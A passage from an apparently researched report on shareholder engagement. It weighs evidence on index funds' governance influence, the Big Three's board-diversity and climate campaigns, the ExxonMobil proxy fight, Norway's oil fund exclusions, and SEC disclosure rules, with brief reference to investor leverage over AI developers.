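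Heath and colleagues' later study has also been challenged. In *Do Index Funds Monitor Revisited*, Gormley and Kim (2026) report a methodological flaw in it. (Gormley also co-wrote both of the papers with Appel.) After correcting the flaw, Gormley and Kim find no change in active funds' ownership when a company switches index. Index funds instead replace institutions that have fewer assets and hold a smaller share of their portfolio in the company. Gormley and Kim find no evidence that index funds monitor companies less than the owners they replace.

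If they are right, active funds did not leave, so the main explanation for the worse governance in the later study fails. The gap in votes between index funds and active funds would remain, since that comparison does not use Russell's indexes. But Brav and colleagues' argument implies that this gap would matter less for companies if index funds mostly replaced small institutions that would also have made little effort. The paper dates from August 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test its correction.

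### From board rules to safety and pollution

The best-supported finding is that index funds side with management more often than active funds do when ISS disagrees with management. Index funds may have helped spread some simple governance rules around 2000, but the evidence for this is disputed, as is the evidence that they have since made governance worse. The Russell results all come from mid-sized companies, worth $2.5 billion on average in the later study, so they may not hold for the largest companies.

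Neither Appel and colleagues nor Heath and colleagues measured injuries, accidents or emissions, and better governance as they define it does not necessarily reduce them. Removing a poison pill makes a takeover easier, which gives managers more reason to raise the share price. They might then prevent accidents that would cost the company money, but they might also cut precautions that mainly protect outsiders. Saint-Jean's study of scandals is the closest evidence on conduct so far, but its main result concerned unusual funds. Campaigns by large index managers, such as those on board diversity and climate, are a more direct test of what ordinary index funds can achieve.

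The Russell method could in principle test for effects on safety, but it would probably miss effects on rare accidents. Suppose 1,000 companies switch index and each has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a given year. They would have about 20 accidents in total. If extra index ownership cut the risk by a tenth, they would have about 18, but the total could easily vary by four or five from year to year by chance alone.

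## Have index managers' campaigns changed companies?

The Russell studies compare companies by the share of each company that index funds own, without data on what the managers asked each company to do. A public campaign is easier to judge because it has a starting date and a stated request. Researchers can check whether companies did what the managers asked, and whether they did it sooner where those managers had more votes.

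### A campaign to put women on boards

On 7 March 2017 State Street announced a campaign to get more women onto company boards. If a company had no women directors and was making no serious effort to find any, State Street would vote against the chair of its nominating committee, which picks board candidates. It publicised the campaign with a bronze statue of a girl facing Wall Street's charging bull. Vanguard's chief executive published an open letter on diversity that August, and in February 2018 BlackRock issued guidelines calling for at least two women on every board. Women's share of board seats at American public companies rose from 13.1% in 2016 to 19.7% in 2019.

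Gormley, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *The Big Three and Board Gender Diversity*, estimated how much of this rise came from the campaigns. (Gormley also co-wrote the Russell studies that were more favourable to index funds.) They measured the Big Three's combined stake in each company at the end of 2016, before the campaigns began. The stake averaged 13.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. They then compared how boards changed between 2014–2016 and 2017–2019 at companies where the stake was large and at those where it was small. They adjusted for the number of women each board already had, because all-male boards were the most likely to add a woman anyway.

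| Outcome | Average | Effect of 8.6 points more Big Three ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Women added to the board each year, minus those who left | 0.13 | 0.10 higher |
| Share of women directors who leave in a year | 6.2% | 2 percentage points lower |
| Women's share of the board | 14.4% | 1.6 percentage points higher |
| Chance that the board is all male | 28.1% | 4.9 percentage points lower |

Some of the effect could be due to company size. The Big Three own more of large companies, which attract more public attention and so may have faced more pressure after the "Me Too" movement against sexual harassment took off in October 2017. When Gormley and colleagues let large and small companies follow different trends, the estimate fell from 0.10 women added a year to about 0.045. The result held after similar adjustments for industry and for a quota that California adopted in 2018.

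The timing is harder to explain without the campaigns. In 2015 and 2016, the Big Three's stake did not predict which companies added women to their boards. State Street's stake did in 2017, while BlackRock's and Vanguard's had no clear effect until 2018. State Street's stake also mattered most at boards with no women, and BlackRock's at boards with fewer than two, as their policies would suggest. A general change in attitudes would be unlikely to match each manager's starting date and target.

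Women's share of board seats rose by 6.6 percentage points between 2016 and 2019. According to the main estimate, 3.9 points of this, or 59%, would not have happened if the Big Three had owned no shares. Allowing for separate trends by company size reduces the 59% to 35%. Gormley and colleagues regard these estimates as minimums, because the campaigns also influenced companies in which the Big Three owned little. For instance, ISS announced in 2018 that it would advise investors to oppose the chairs of nominating committees at companies with all-male boards, and attributed the change partly to BlackRock and State Street.

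### What the votes against directors added

Other investors had already asked for more women on boards, with little success. Two Californian pension funds set up a database of candidates in 2011, and the US branch of the 30% Club, which relied on voluntary action, started in 2014. Until 2016, companies kept adding about one woman a year for every twelve companies. By 2019 the rate was one for every four.

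The Big Three backed their request with votes. In 2017 State Street opposed nearly 70% of nominating chairs at companies with no women directors, up from about 20% in earlier years. At other companies it continued to oppose about 10%. BlackRock's opposition to nominating committee members at companies with fewer than two women directors rose from about 7% to nearly 30% in 2019. Vanguard's opposition rose less, from 9% to 18% of directors at companies with all-male boards in 2019.

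These votes rarely remove anyone, but they are public and may damage a director's prospects elsewhere. Directors whom one of the Big Three opposed in 2017 or 2018 held an average of 1.51 board seats in 2016 and 1.32 in 2019, a significantly larger fall than among other directors. This is weak evidence of a penalty, since directors of badly run companies might lose seats anyway.

Investors may also influence companies by explaining their votes. In *Voting Rationales*, Michaely, Rubio and Yi (2025) studied more than 780,000 explanations that 273 investors gave for their votes on directors between 2014 and 2022. A lack of diversity was one of the most common reasons for opposing a director, and Michaely and colleagues report that companies later adjusted their boards.

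If the campaigns worked because of index managers' votes, they should have worked less well at dual-class companies, where founders hold shares with extra votes. Gormley and colleagues estimated that the effect was half as large at these companies, and could not distinguish it from zero. But dual-class companies made up 6.7% of the sample, too few for a reliable answer.

### Whether the new directors had real posts

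A company could have satisfied the Big Three by appointing a woman and keeping her away from important decisions. Much of a board's work happens in committees, so Gormley and colleagues checked who sat on them. When the Big Three owned 8.6 percentage points more of a company, its women directors became 2.3 points more likely to chair a committee (the average was 39.3%) and 1.5 points more likely to sit on the nominating committee, where they could influence later appointments. Their chances of chairing the whole board or the pay committee did not change.

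Companies also looked beyond their usual candidates, appointing women who were less likely to have a previous connection to the chief executive or to have been chief executives themselves. Other investors don't seem to have thought these women less able than the new men. Mutual funds outside the Big Three voted for newly appointed women 95% of the time and for newly appointed men 91% of the time.

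*Continuity and Change on Corporate Boards* (Cziraki and Robertson, 2026) also finds that women gained committee posts as their share of board seats rose, except on executive committees. About a third of the time, a board grew when it added a woman, then returned to its earlier size within three years as another director left. The men who left had served as long as usual, so companies seem mostly to have waited for seats to open instead of pushing anyone out. Companies could therefore do what the Big Three asked with little disruption.

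Gormley and colleagues did not measure whether companies then made better decisions or became more valuable. They warn that index managers who focus on what they can easily check at thousands of companies may impose a rule that doesn't suit every company.

### After the managers dropped the demand

In early 2025 all three managers withdrew or softened their policies on board diversity, as Sasfai, Mencher and Flynn (2025) describe in *Board Diversity*. A federal appeals court had struck down the Nasdaq exchange's diversity rules, and President Trump had issued orders against diversity programmes. BlackRock dropped its target of 30% diversity but said it might still oppose directors at S&P 500 companies whose boards were far from the norm. Vanguard dropped its demand for at least some diversity of gender, race and ethnicity but also kept a reference to market norms. State Street removed all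 its numerical targets and left the choice of directors to nominating committees. ISS stopped considering diversity at American companies.

Companies then appointed fewer women. According to the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2026), women made up 29% of new independent directors at S&P 500 companies in 2026, compared with 38% in 2025 and 32% a decade earlier. *Q3 2025 Gender Diversity Index* (Chen, 2025) reports that in the Russell 3000, which includes smaller companies, women's share of new directors fell during 2025 from 30.6% to 22.3%, the lowest in that series.

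The managers' retreat is only one possible cause of the decline. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the share of new S&P 500 directors who were women or from racial minorities peaked at 72% in 2021 and 2022 and had been falling since, so the decline began well before the managers changed their policies. Boards also recruited more current and former chief executives, few of whom are women, and the government was threatening companies with fines over diversity programmes. The head of one analytics firm said the big investors' retreat had eased the pressure, but figures for all companies together do not show how much each influence mattered. Repeating Gormley and colleagues' comparison in reverse would help, because if the Big Three's withdrawal mattered, appointments of women should have fallen most at companies where the Big Three own the largest stakes.

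The make-up of whole boards has changed much less than that of new appointments. Women held a record 34.3% of S&P 500 seats in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and only about 7% of directors are new each year. If women are 29% of new directors and 34.3% of those who leave, their share of all seats falls by less than 0.4 percentage points a year. The campaigns' effect on boards could therefore outlast the campaigns by many years, even if companies immediately returned to their old way of choosing directors.

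### The Big Three and carbon emissions

Emissions matter more to outsiders than who sits on a board, but it is harder to show that shareholders reduced them. In *The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world*, Azar, Duro and colleagues (2021) collected data on which companies the Big Three engaged with and found that the managers focused on large, high-emitting companies in which they had big stakes. Among companies in MSCI's international stock indexes, those with more Big Three ownership went on to emit less carbon dioxide. This pattern grew stronger in later years, as the managers publicly committed to environmental goals.

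*A way forward for reducing corporate carbon emissions?*, published by IESE Business School, where all four researchers worked, presented this as a sign that the managers were having "a positive impact". The paper's abstract describes the result more cautiously, as an association consistent with effective engagement.

The Big Three's campaigns may not have caused this association. They chose to talk to the largest emitters, which had the most emissions to cut and were also under pressure from governments, customers and campaigners. Some would have cut emissions anyway. Outside pressure also grew during the later years, when the association was strongest. Azar and colleagues describe their result as robust, but the evidence on cause is weaker than in the study of boards, where three managers made specific requests on three different dates. Some companies may also have lowered their own emissions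 by selling high-emission plants.

Critics doubted the managers' influence on emissions because of how they voted. The campaign group ShareAction examined 146 environmental, social and governance resolutions from 2021, of which 30 won a majority. It found that another 18 would have won if one or more of the three largest managers had supported them (Smith, 2022, *How fund managers use their power to drive ESG change*). A governance specialist at another fund manager told Smith that large institutions often prefer to discuss such matters privately. That may be true, but Heath and colleagues found little sign in their tests that private talks were replacing opposing votes.

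Joint campaigns attracted similar criticism. Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors founded in 2017, asked 167 of the world's largest corporate polluters to cut their emissions. S&P Global's *Investor networks that promised big on climate are falling short, critics say* reports that a third of the companies had not set a goal of net-zero emissions about four years later.

The managers have since scaled back their support for climate campaigns. BlackRock joined the coalition in 2020 and largely withdrew in early 2024, when State Street also left (Almazora, *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*, 2026). Vanguard never joined. In the first half of 2024, State Street supported 6% of environmental proposals (InvestmentNews, *Big three US money managers cut ESG support*, 2024). Over roughly the same period, BlackRock supported 4% of environmental and social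 proposals, and Vanguard supported none. If the managers' engagement caused the earlier emissions cuts, the link between their ownership and lower emissions should have weakened since.

### How Engine No. 1 won three seats at ExxonMobil

In May 2021, ExxonMobil's shareholders elected three candidates from Engine No. 1, a small new investment firm, to the oil company's twelve-member board. Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of Exxon, worth roughly $40 million when the campaign began. According to Mother Jones' *Trump's SEC is threatening big investors that pushed ExxonMobil on climate risk* (2026), the firm argued mainly that Exxon had performed badly for its shareholders. Exxon's share price had lagged, the Dow Jones index had dropped the company in 2020, and the pandemic had destroyed its profits. Many investors also hoped the new directors would take climate change more seriously.

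Engine No. 1 won largely because it persuaded the biggest managers. All of the Big Three supported changes to the board, although they rarely vote for rival candidates. (The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, criticised some managers' conduct in this campaign in 2026 but brought no charges.)

Engine No. 1 studied the company and found new directors for it, which the index managers had not done, and the index managers supplied the votes that Engine No. 1 lacked. Index managers' votes often decide whether an activist's candidates win. Suppose the Big Three cast 25% of the votes in a contest and an activist casts 1%. The activist needs about a third of the remaining votes to reach half if the Big Three support it, and about two-thirds if they oppose it.

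This arrangement works only if an activist finds the contest worth its cost. If Engine No. 1 had spent the average $10.7 million on its contest, it would have needed to raise Exxon's value by about 27% to recover that sum from its $40 million stake alone. It may have had other reasons to run the contest, such as building its reputation. Index managers cannot count on an activist to challenge every company they would like to change, especially if the change would not raise the share price.

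Exxon showed little sign of changing direction after the vote. In January 2022 it announced that it aimed to reach net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, a target that leaves out the fuel its customers burn. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large American shale oil producer, for about $60 billion in shares. The new directors may have influenced decisions that outsiders cannot see, and nobody knows what the old board would have done. Oil prices also rose sharply in 2022, so it is hard to tell how much the new directors contributed to Exxon's better financial results.

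At least two of the three directors stayed on the board. City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), a shareholder's lawsuit against Exxon and its board, names Kaisa Hietala and Alexander Karsner among the directors. But the company has become harder to challenge. Grogan-Fenn (2025) reports in *Pushing Passivity* that the regulator let Exxon offer individual shareholders a programme that automatically votes their shares as the board recommends. PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation*, a critique on a platform for responsible investors, objects that the programme offers no other way to vote and could entrench the board. In May 2026 shareholders approved moving Exxon's legal home from New Jersey to Texas and rejected all the shareholder proposals, according to Quartr's *Exxon Mobil (XOM) Proxy filing summary*.

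### Five features of campaigns that worked

The table compares the cases on five features that might explain why index managers succeed.

| | Women on boards | Carbon emissions | ExxonMobil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible request | Yes, anyone can count the women on a board | Partly, since a company can sell plants to cut its own figures | Yes, named candidates |
| Low cost to the company | Yes | Often not | Yes, though not for the directors who lost their seats |
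| One standard for all companies | Yes, at least one or two women | No | No |
| Credible vote against directors | Yes | Weak, according to critics | Yes, with rival candidates |
| Agreement with shareholder value | Claimed by the managers, but unproven | Varies by company | Yes, the campaign was mainly about returns |
| Result | More women, some in important posts | Lower emissions, but the cause is uncertain | Three seats, but little visible change in strategy |

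Voting against directors is the best-supported explanation for the success of the Big Three's campaigns for women on boards. Earlier campaigns also made a visible and inexpensive request, but achieved little without such votes. Saint-Jean likewise found that companies responded more to voice when more of their directors were up for re-election. However, the earlier campaigners owned far fewer shares than the Big Three, which may also explain why they achieved less.

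A single standard helps an index manager with a small staff, who has to apply it to thousands of companies. The Exxon vote shows that a campaign can win without one if somebody else studies the company. It is harder to assess how much success depends on a request agreeing with shareholder value. Engine No. 1 based its case on Exxon's returns, and the Big Three said that diverse boards would make better decisions, though Gormley and colleagues cite other researchers who think the managers also wanted to attract socially minded clients. Neither case shows what happens when a request clearly lowers profit. Cutting emissions would lower profit at some companies, and the evidence of success is weakest there.

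Three cases cannot establish a rule. They cover at most three of the 32 possible combinations of the five features, and the features tend to occur together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. These campaigns are also unusually famous, and others with the same features may have failed without being studied or reported in the news.

The 2025 withdrawal suggests another condition, that the managers must be willing to keep asking. Women directors were as easy to count in 2025 as in 2017, and appointing them cost companies no more. The managers could have kept voting against all-male boards, but they stopped when doing so became politically risky.

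## Do investors who can sell get more from engagement?

If being able to sell makes an investor's requests more persuasive, companies should respond more to active managers, hedge funds and pension funds than to the Big Three. The results are hard to compare, because investors who can sell also differ from index managers in other ways. They choose which companies to own, they often employ analysts who study those companies closely, and some put most of their money into just a few.

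### What private requests achieve

Most engagement is private, so much of the evidence comes from investors who gave researchers access to their records. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015), in *Active ownership*, used the records of a large institutional investor committed to responsible investment. The investor made 2,152 requests to 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009, often contacting a company several times about the same request. According to Karakaş (2015), in a summary also called *Active Ownership*, companies made the requested change in 18% of cases. The rate was 24% for governance requests and 13% for environmental and social requests, which also took more contacts (3.7 on average, against 2.2). Successful requests took almost a year and a half on average, though half of them succeeded within a year.

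Over the year after the first contact, the companies' shares returned 2.3 percentage points more than those of companies of similar size. The gain was 7.1 points where the request succeeded, and Karakaş reports no market reaction where it failed. But if the 18% of requests that succeeded brought 7.1 points and the rest brought nothing, the average would be 1.3 points, not 2.3. Failed requests were therefore probably followed by gains of about 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A 2012 draft of *Active Ownership* estimated gains of 1.8 points overall and 4.4 for successes, so the estimates also depend on how the researchers calculated them.

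The requests may not have caused the gains. A company whose business is improving can more easily grant a request, and the improvement may also raise its share price. Karakaş reports that companies agreed more often when they were able to change and had a reputation to protect.

The records contain one sign of an advantage that index managers lack. A year after companies granted environmental or social requests, the investor and other socially minded funds had increased their stakes in them. A company that expected this had an extra reason to agree. But the funds did not increase their stakes after companies granted governance requests, which succeeded almost twice as often, so the prospect of more share purchases can't have been the main reason companies agreed.

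Help from other investors mattered too, especially for environmental and social requests. In a later paper, *Coordinated Engagements*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li found that joint campaigns worked well when some investors led the talks and others supported them. Campaigns succeeded more often when the lead investors came from the company's own country. An index manager could support the lead investors even if it could not sell its shares.

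### How the choice of targets distorts success rates

Asset managers supply the records behind most of this research. *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) warns that managers can choose requests that companies already plan to grant. Successes make the managers' engagement look effective, and they hear about companies' plans when they meet executives.

Suppose a request raises any company's chance of making a change by five percentage points. An investor that approaches companies with a 10% chance of changing anyway will report a 15% success rate, while one that approaches companies with a 60% chance will report 65%, though its requests had no more effect. *Shareholder Engagement on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance* (Barko, Cremers and Renneboog, 2022) found a pattern of this kind in an activist investor's requests to 660 companies around the world. The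 requests succeeded more often at companies that already had good environmental and social records.

Selection can also make engagement look worse than it is. In Saint-Jean's raw data, companies with more shares held by funds that supported social proposals later had more scandals, apparently because those funds were drawn to companies whose behaviour was already getting worse. The link reversed only when Saint-Jean isolated changes in ownership whose causes were unrelated to the companies.

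### Investors who buy shares in order to intervene

Some funds buy into a company because they think they can improve it. *Returns to Shareholder Activism* (Becht, Franks, Mayer and Rossi, 2009) draws on the internal files of one such fund, the UK Focus Fund, which belonged to Hermes, the fund manager owned by BT's pension scheme. The fund bought stakes in British companies that were doing badly and pressed them, mostly in private, to make changes such as replacing executives or selling divisions. Between 1998 and 2004 it beat the British stock market by 4.9 percentage points a year after fees. Becht and colleagues attributed most of this outperformance to the engagements and little to skill at picking shares.

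Hedge funds do the same thing more publicly. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang, Partnoy and Thomas, 2008) studied American campaigns between 2001 and 2006. The funds got all or part of what they wanted in about two-thirds of cases. The targets' shares rose about 7% more than the market around the time a campaign was announced, and the gain did not reverse over the following year.

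That 7% could partly reflect good stock picking, since investors may read the announcement as a sign that the shares are cheap. To test this, Brav, Jiang and Kim (2015) looked at hedge funds that already held a large stake as passive investors, filing a Schedule 13G, and then switched to a 13D to intervene. Factories at the target companies still became more productive, which stock picking would not explain. Workers' wages did not keep up with the rise in productivity, so the gains went mainly to shareholders.

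DeHaan, Larcker and McClure (2019) later found that the long-term returns came from the smallest fifth of targets, which were worth about $22 million on average. They found no reliable gain at the rest. The companies that matter most for AI safety are tens of thousands of times larger than those small targets.

The threat to sell plays little part in hedge fund campaigns. Directors fear a contested election, and a fund that sold before getting its changes would usually give up the profit it wanted. Being free to trade matters because it lets the fund build a stake in a company it has picked and later sell at a higher price, which pays for the campaign. An index fund can do neither. But hedge funds mostly ask for changes that raise the share price, so their record is weak evidence about requests that would cost a company money.

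### A letter sent to companies at random

An investor that chooses at random which companies to engage with can't favour those that are easy to persuade. Heeb and Kölbel studied engagement this way with an index provider, a firm that designs indexes and licenses them to investors. The provider's climate indexes included 1,227 companies that had not committed to a "science-based" target for cutting emissions. (A non-profit, the Science Based Targets initiative, checks whether such targets fit the goals of the Paris climate agreement.) In February 2022 the provider's chief executive wrote to the chairs of 300 of these companies, which the researchers had drawn at random within each country.

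The letter warned each company that it belonged to at least one of the climate indexes and would need a verified target to stay there. Under rules already public, the indexes would gradually reduce the weight of companies without a commitment and drop them in March 2025. Companies that had committed but had no verified target would have until March 2030. One stricter index applied earlier deadlines, and the letter mentioned that asset owners with several trillion dollars backed it. The letter asked the company to commit by the end of 2022 and offered to discuss the matter. To commit, a company only had to write to the initiative and promise to submit a target within 24 months.

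| Position after one year | 300 companies that got the letter | 927 companies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment only | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Verified target | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Either | 21.0% | 15.7% |

If the letter had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 28. The main estimate is that the letter raised a company's probability of committing by a third, with a plausible range of 6% to 64%.

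About 16 companies committed because of the letter. An index provider that counted every commitment as a success would have claimed 63, but three-quarters of those companies would have committed anyway. Dimson and colleagues report an 18% success rate, and nobody knows how many of those successes would also have happened without engagement.

In the first year, the letter produced only promises. Kölbel and Heeb followed the companies for longer in *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, a working paper first issued in 2024 and since updated. Within two years, the letter had raised by 6.4 percentage points the share of companies that had committed to a target or set one. After four years, it had lowered reported emissions by about 18%, with no detectable effect on the companies' value.

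It is hard to believe that one letter cut emissions by 18%. If that figure is an average across all 300 companies, and the letter reduced emissions only at the 6.4% that adopted a target because of it, those companies would have had to cut their emissions by about 280%, which is impossible. Either the letter also reduced emissions at many other companies, or it changed reported emissions more than actual emissions, or the estimate is too high. The letter's effect on commitments is much better established than its effect on emissions.

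### Whether the letter or the threat persuaded them

All 1,227 companies faced exclusion under the same rules, whether or not they got a letter. The experiment therefore measures the effect of reminding a company of an existing threat. Heeb and Kölbel conclude that exit and voice strengthen each other, because the threat worked better once somebody had explained it. But no company received a letter without a threat, which is the only kind an ordinary index manager can send. Such a letter might have worked just as well or not at all. Heeb and Kölbel leave open whether engagement works for investors who cannot or will not divest.

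The financial threat was small. Funds that directly tracked the provider's climate indexes held roughly $100 million, or about $50,000 for each of the 1,964 companies in them. The average company in the experiment was worth more than $23 billion. Funds tracking this type of index from any provider held about €62 billion, probably around 0.1% of the value of those companies. Larger institutions also licensed the provider's indexes, but neither the researchers nor the companies knew how much they would sell. By Berk and van Binsbergen's estimates, sales close to the size of the known holdings would hardly move a share price.

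Directors may therefore have worried more about being publicly dropped from a climate index than about the sales. Or they may have taken the letter as a sign that their largest shareholders cared about targets. An index manager could apply either kind of pressure without selling anything, for example by publishing a list of companies that fall short of its policy.

An index fund can also credibly threaten to sell if its clients choose an index with conditions for membership. The fund then has to sell its shares in any company that breaks the conditions, without a decision by the manager. Heeb and Kölbel (2025), in slides for a conference at the London School of Economics, suggest that index providers could offer this kind of engagement on behalf of many investors at once. But most money in index funds follows broad indexes with no such conditions. A condition for AI developers would also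 need to be as easy to check as a company's listing in a public register of climate targets.

The request also cost companies little to meet, at least at first, and it came from a chief executive. Heeb and Kölbel caution that more expensive requests, or letters from more junior staff, might not have the same effect. They also left out 63 companies on the Climate Action 100+ list because that coalition was already pressing them to set targets. The result therefore doesn't cover the very largest emitters, though the effect was clear among the larger and more polluting half of the remaining companies.

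### Comparing funds that sell with funds that vote

Saint-Jean's study is the most direct comparison of voice and exit. It found that voice prevented scandals and that exit, on average, did not. This result depends on how Saint-Jean classified the funds. Saint-Jean identified voice funds by their votes on social proposals, and exit funds by their portfolios, after allowing for other reasons to hold a company's shares, such as its size and profitability. The study then added up the percentage of each company that each group owned.

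The exit funds carried out their threat. After a scandal they sold 7.5% of their holding in the company, and within a year they had sold almost 20%. But the initial sales came to only 0.15% of the company's shares, which implies that exit funds owned about 2% of the company and sold about 0.4% of it within a year. Most companies could ignore sales of that size. The finding that exit had no average effect may therefore reflect how small the funds' holdings were.

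Companies may also not have known about the threat. Saint-Jean inferred it from the funds' portfolios. Most of these funds probably never announced what would make them sell, so a board would have had to do the same analysis. In Heeb and Kölbel's experiment, even companies subject to published rules responded to a reminder. Exit funds might do better if they told companies what they expected.

Voice funds were much more visible, and directors had more to fear from them. The chance that at least one director resigned in the quarter of a scandal rose by 11 percentage points where voice funds owned an above-average stake, but did not change significantly where they owned less. The effect on scandals was strongest for fund companies that backed at least 95% of the social proposals, and was no longer statistically reliable when Saint-Jean counted every fund company that backed at least half. The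 Big Three have recently supported very few such proposals, so their votes are unlikely to have the same effect.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A fund's votes are only a rough guide to what it says in private. Some voice funds were actively managed and could have sold as well, though the result held for index funds alone. Saint-Jean measured what happened when voice funds lost shares, and companies may not respond in the opposite way when such funds buy. The effect faded after about six quarters and is surprisingly large for such small changes in ownership. Only 406 companies had any scandals in the data, so a few unusual cases could have strongly influenced the estimate.

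### Norway's fund, which used both

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil and gas income abroad. It owns shares in more than 7,000 companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The fund was worth about $2.3 trillion in October 2026. It holds most of the market, as an index fund does, and it votes its shares and talks to companies. Until November 2025 it also sold its shares in companies that broke its ethical rules.

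An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and advised Norges Bank, the central bank that runs the fund. The bank made the final decision and could exclude a company or place it under observation, normally for four years. It had to exclude makers of tobacco and certain weapons. For misconduct such as forced labour or severe environmental damage, exclusion was optional, and the council first sent the company a draft of its recommendation. The company therefore knew what it was accused of and what would happen if it didn't respond. Most companies are told less than this by a shareholder who might sell.

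The Council on Ethics, in *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, lists what Norges Bank did with its advice over those eleven years.

| Decision | Companies |
|---|---|
| Excluded | 88 |
| Placed under observation | 23 |
| Followed up through engagement instead | 10 |
| Exclusion lifted | 20 |
| Observation ended | 12 |

Norges Bank had also excluded 65 companies under a separate rule on coal, without the council's involvement. Of the 12 observations that ended, two led to exclusion. The other ten ended because the council no longer considered the risk of serious violations unacceptable.

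These figures are consistent with companies changing to avoid exclusion, but they don't show that this happened. A company may have ended a violation because of a lawsuit or a new government, or sold the offending business. Norges Bank may also have chosen observation for the companies most likely to improve. It chose observation for seven companies that the council had wanted to exclude. The council's list includes no comparison with similar companies that the fund did not own or had not investigated. The council did ask for evidence beyond promises, such as action plans and reports from whistleblowers, because it found that companies do not always put their policies into practice.

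Each time the fund sold its shares in a company it had excluded, the council published its full reasoning, often based on months or years of investigation, and other investors used it, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. The published findings may have been worse for the company than the sale.

### Why Norway suspended its exclusions

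In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, the American machinery maker, because Israel was using the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department objected. On 4 November Norway's parliament voted by 85 to 17 to suspend ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared the Caterpillar decision would become a "template" for selling shares in technology companies. According to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025), the companies at risk were Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, because of their work for the Israeli government.

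Stoltenberg's argument was about the fund's returns. He told parliament that seven companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Broadcom) made up 16% of the fund's shares, as HotNews.ro reported in *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei*. He said that if the fund had to exclude them, it would no longer be a broad global index fund. If the fund sold all seven and they then returned 10 percentage points more than its other shares over a year, its share portfolio would trail the market by 1.6 percentage points. That would be a serious loss for a fund that pays for a quarter of Norway's public spending.

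Opponents saw a different motive. A Socialist Left member of parliament said the government was afraid of President Trump's reaction. The government denied acting out of concern about upsetting the United States, where more than half of the fund's assets are invested. Either motive would make it harder for the fund to threaten a large American company with exclusion.

Since 7 November 2025 the council has sent Norges Bank unpublished risk assessments instead of recommendations to exclude companies. The bank responds mainly by talking to the companies and voting. It can still sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate, but according to MyJoyOnline it had made no divestments in response to the council's work by mid-October 2026.

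In its report of 15 October 2026, the committee proposed that Norges Bank should normally exclude a company only after engagement has failed, and should continue to publish its reasons for exclusions. The council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The head of the council said he would resign if the government adopted the plan, because it would leave the council without any power (ABC Color, *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza*, 2026). The government expects to present its own proposals in spring 2027, so the suspension remains in force.

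### How much the option to sell adds

The suspension has created something close to the test that other research lacks. The fund owned much the same companies and applied the same standards to their conduct before and after November 2025, but afterwards it could no longer credibly threaten to exclude them. If the threat made companies change, those under investigation should now change more slowly. Outsiders will struggle to check this, because the council no longer publishes its assessments of new cases, and a year or two may be too short to see a difference. Until somebody runs such a test, any estimate of how much investors' influence comes from being able to sell, rather than from their other advantages, will rest on judgement.

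Investors who can sell probably owe most of their real advantage to expertise and focus. The largest gains come from funds that studied a few companies and intervened in them, and the option to sell was not these funds' main source of pressure. Greater skill in private talks doesn't seem to explain the advantage either, since Heath and colleagues inferred that active and index managers expect similar gains from each company they approach. An index manager could close part of the gap by hiring more people, or by supporting a specialist, as the Big Three did at ExxonMobil. Choosing easy targets raises reported success rates a good deal without increasing what investors achieve.

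Investors who can sell seem to get more from engagement when the company knows about the threat to sell, the request is cheap to meet, and the chief executive's wealth depends on the share price. In the one randomised experiment, a letter that combined a request with a threat of exclusion persuaded about 5% of companies, and a letter without the threat might have persuaded some of them. None of these studies shows that a threat to sell adds much when the request is expensive to meet.

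An investor's freedom to sell also shrinks as the company grows. Norway's fund had no legal duty to own Microsoft or Alphabet, both of which develop advanced AI, and had a working system for selling companies on ethical grounds. Norway's government suspended that system when it seemed likely to apply to these two companies. A very large investor that is formally free to sell companies of that size may have little more leverage over them than an index fund does.

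## What may index managers in the United States still ask for?

An investor that cannot sell its shares has to rely on talking to companies and voting. Since February 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has narrowed what the largest index managers can safely do with either. They may still tell a company what they think and vote against its directors, but they run a legal risk if they tell it that their votes depend on whether it does as they ask.

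### Two disclosure forms

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company's voting shares must disclose it publicly, normally by filing Schedule 13D within five business days. The investor must state its purpose, describe any plans for the company and keep the form up to date. Schedule 13G is much shorter. Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions, “Group” Formation* (2026) explains that it is open to passive investors with less than 20% and to institutions that hold shares in the ordinary course of business. Both kinds of investor must certify that they do not hold the shares with the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control of the company.

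A manager that votes its clients' shares counts as the owner of those shares for this purpose. Handing the votes back to clients would not usually bring its holding below 5%, because the law also treats a manager as the owner of shares it has the power to buy and sell.

The rule most restricts the managers with the most votes. A pension fund that owns 1% of a company files neither form and can threaten the directors openly. But if six such funds agree to act together, the law treats them as one owner of 6%, and they have to file.

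Early backers of a newly listed company also have more freedom. According to the SEC (2017), an investor that passed 5% before the listing can file the short form without certifying anything about its purpose. It can keep doing so unless it buys more than 2% of the shares within twelve months. An index fund normally buys after the listing, so its manager has to certify that it is passive to use the short form.

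### What losing the short form would cost

Almazora describes the consequences as mainly paperwork, though the paperwork is onerous for a manager that holds more than 5% of most large companies. Two other consequences could matter more to an index fund.

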